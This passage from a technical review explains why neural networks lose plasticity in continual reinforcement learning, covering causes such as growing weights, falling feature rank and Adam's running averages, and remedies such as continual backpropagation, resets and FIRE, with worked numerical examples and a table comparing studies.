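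Growing weights can also slow learning by making the error much more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. Suppose an update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 100a in one direction and by 1 − a in another, where a is the step size. The first error shrinks only if a is below 0.02. At a = 0.01, the first error vanishes in one update, but the second takes 69 updates to halve. With Adam, large weights also take longer to unlearn, because each update moves a weight by roughly the step size. A weight of 10 therefore takes ten times as long to reach 0 as a weight of 1.

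The features can also become too similar to one another. If a network gives cells 3 and 4 of the corridor the same features, no change to its last layer can give them different predictions. Researchers measure this with the *rank* of the features, the number of independent directions in which they vary. Dohare and colleagues use the effective rank, which also accounts for how much of the variation each direction carries. With four directions, it is 4 if they carry equal shares and about 1.2 if one carries 97% and the others 1% each. A low rank does not hurt performance on the task that produced it, but it is a poor starting point for learning the next task.

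Finally, the optimiser can carry over statistics from the old target. Adam sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With standard settings, the first average covers about 10 updates and the second about 1,000. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and jumps to 1 when the target changes. Ten updates later, the first average has reached 0.65, but the root of the second is only 0.10. Adam then moves the weight 6.5 times as far as it would under a steady gradient, and a step that large can kill units. The retuning that helped the walking robot made both averages cover the same number of updates, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 1 because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

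*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) tested several of these causes, including dead units and falling rank, and found that none could explain the loss of plasticity in all the settings studied. In one of the *Nature* experiments, dropout, which switches off random units during training, made this loss of plasticity worse but had little effect on dead units, weight size or rank.

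Lyle and colleagues conclude from their 2024 experiments that networks lose plasticity through several independent mechanisms, so blocking one does not stop the others. One of these mechanisms does not require drift. Networks that had trained on targets with a large constant added were slower to learn new targets afterwards, and the larger the constant, the worse they did. Long-range predictions can also have large targets. A steady sensor reading of 1 has a value of 80 at the Critterbot's longest time scale, so a neural network could lose plasticity just by learning that value correctly.

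### Replacing units, resetting networks and pulling weights back

*Continual backpropagation* trains a network in the usual way but keeps replacing a few of its least useful units. It scores each unit by a running average of

|output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit with an output of 0.2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.1 contributes 0.12 to this average. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the new unit does not affect predictions at first. It protects new units from replacement for a set number of updates because they start with a score of 0.

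For the walking robot, the algorithm replaced one ten-thousandth of the unprotected units per update and protected new ones for 10,000 updates. In the long run, about half the units in each layer are therefore protected at any time, so the intervention is larger than it looks from the replacement rate alone. In reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues always combined the algorithm with L2 regularisation, because the algorithm alone was too sensitive to its settings. L2 alone had to be ten times as strong to prevent the decline, and at that strength it kept the robot from finding the best walks.

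L2 pulls every weight towards 0, but if a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all close to 0, both sets have almost no gradient and the unit barely learns. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes pulling the weights back towards their initial random values instead, because a new network is known to learn well. This permanently biases the weights towards those initial values. For example, if the best value for a weight is 3, it started at 0.1, and the penalty is a tenth as strong as the error term, the weight settles at 2.74.

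A reset is more drastic. The agent discards some or all of its weights, keeps its replay buffer, and relearns from the stored data. Performance drops after every reset, which is a serious problem for a robot at work. *AltNet* (2025) describes a way to avoid these drops by alternating between networks. A reset network also relearns from stale rewards if the cumulant has drifted, and an agent with no buffer has to start again from scratch.

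Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest reset that restores plasticity. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. FIRE keeps the directions and sets all the factors to 1, which gives the matrix closest to the old one among those that stretch every direction equally. In practice it divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeats the update

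s ← 1.5s − 0.5s³

which pushes every factor s towards 1. If the original factors are 3 and 0.1, five rounds bring the larger to 1 but the smaller only to about 0.25. Han and colleagues found that five rounds were enough for strong gains, so evening out the factors partly seems to do most of the work.

FIRE was tested on three Atari games and three simulated humanoid tasks, with one reset halfway through training. It matched or beat a full reset and two other methods in nearly every case. But the games and tasks didn't change during training, so the drift came only from the agent's own learning. Every agent also kept its replay buffer. The results show that a gentle reset can work as well as a full one, but not that it helps an agent follow a drifting reward.

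### Learners without replay

Streaming agents, which learn from each transition once and store nothing, need plasticity most, because a large buffer dilutes new data and hides their effect. A full reset also suits streaming agents least. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) explains that their training was long unstable, a separate problem that normalising the observations and the network's layers has greatly reduced. The paper, from September 2026, notes that no earlier work had explored streaming agents for continual adaptation in robotics. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) calls learning good features without a buffer an open challenge. In the friction experiment with the four-legged robot, a streaming agent recovered from changes better than agents with replay. Comparing its network with a new one after hundreds of changes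 would show whether that ability lasts.

It isn't clear that normalisation protects plasticity in addition to stability. Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that layer normalisation with weight decay almost eliminated plasticity loss in a range of artificial tasks. However, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise they tested. Other recent work adds to the list of causes of plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms from theory and proposes a remedy for shrinking gradients, one of the two. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions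 significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

### Is plasticity or stability the bottleneck?

Resets and new units are meant to help networks that gradually stop learning, but they may not help every agent in a changing world. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* reports that protecting old weights worked better than resetting them under gradual drift. In a separate study, Anand and Precup found that continual backpropagation added little on Craftax-Classic.

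Part of the disagreement comes from how abruptly the data change. Lyle and colleagues (2024) varied this using a network that memorised random labels for images. They replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, replacing smaller fractions more often to keep the total change the same. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, while larger fractions caused much steeper declines. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next on four image and text benchmarks and also found much less loss of plasticity than with sudden switches. They argue that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. Their proof assumes that a good solution always stays nearby.

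| Study | What changed | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Atari games | Abrupt, recurring | Severe loss of plasticity |
| Dohare and colleagues | Friction under a robot | Abrupt, new values | Severe loss of plasticity |
| Lyle and colleagues (2024) | Image labels | Small to total, new labels | More loss with larger changes |
| Liu and Mou | Images, labels and text | Abrupt or blended, new tasks | Less loss when blended |
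| Chua, Precup and Richards | Body mass, slippery floor | Gradual, mostly recurring | Stability mattered more |

Gradual change can still reduce a network's ability to learn, though. Dohare and colleagues also trained very small networks on a problem in which one input bit flipped at a time. The error fell at first and then rose with all six activation functions they tried. Their robot lost plasticity even on a floor with constant friction, where nothing in its environment changed.

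The length of training probably matters as much as the kind of change. The walking and running experiments by Chua, Precup and Richards lasted two million steps, whereas PPO collapsed on the constant floor only after about three million. The algorithms differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the walking and running agents may have lost little plasticity, in which case a reset halfway through would mostly have destroyed useful learning. Training length can't be the full explanation, because protecting old weights also performed best in the slippery Four Rooms, where training lasted 20 million steps.

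Chua, Precup and Richards acknowledge that they didn't measure plasticity directly. Pausing their runs at intervals to compare a copy of the network with a new one would show whether the network ever lacked plasticity. One agent can also suffer from both plasticity loss and unstable TD learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained a replay-based agent on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but unstable TD learning became the main cause of failure in the most difficult noisy settings.

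### Many predictions in one network

Nobody seems to have measured how plasticity changes as more drifting predictions share a network. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 study by Lyle and colleagues, in which one agent also predicted the values of random cumulants. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, this agent had higher-rank features and a higher score than agents without the extra predictions. In complex games with frequent rewards, the extra predictions could slow learning. Each comparison used three seeds and didn't vary the number of predictions. The experiment on learned weight decay used a 20-output network whose outputs changed at different speeds, but it compared training methods, not old networks with new ones.

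Sharing one network among many predictions could help or harm learning. Twenty predictions, none of them a weighted sum of the others, need at least twenty independent features, so learning them should keep the rank from collapsing. But one cumulant with large, sudden changes could kill shared units, and every prediction would lose those features. At the water-treatment plant, each sensor has a separate network, so the damage would be limited to one prediction.

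Continual backpropagation could further harm predictions with small values. Its score adds up the sizes of a unit's outgoing weights, so a unit used only for a prediction with values up to 1 will tend to score far below one used for a prediction with values up to 80. The algorithm would replace the low-scoring unit sooner, even if the smaller prediction depended on it entirely. Rescaling the predictions to a common range would avoid this.

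An experiment could train networks of equal size on 1, 10 and 100 GVFs, let some of the cumulants drift, and regularly test how well a copy of each network learns to predict a new cumulant compared with a newly initialised network. It should include successor features with fixed reward features, because the agent can then track a drifting cumulant with linear regression, which doesn't lose plasticity. The network that learns the successor features could still lose plasticity because its own targets change.
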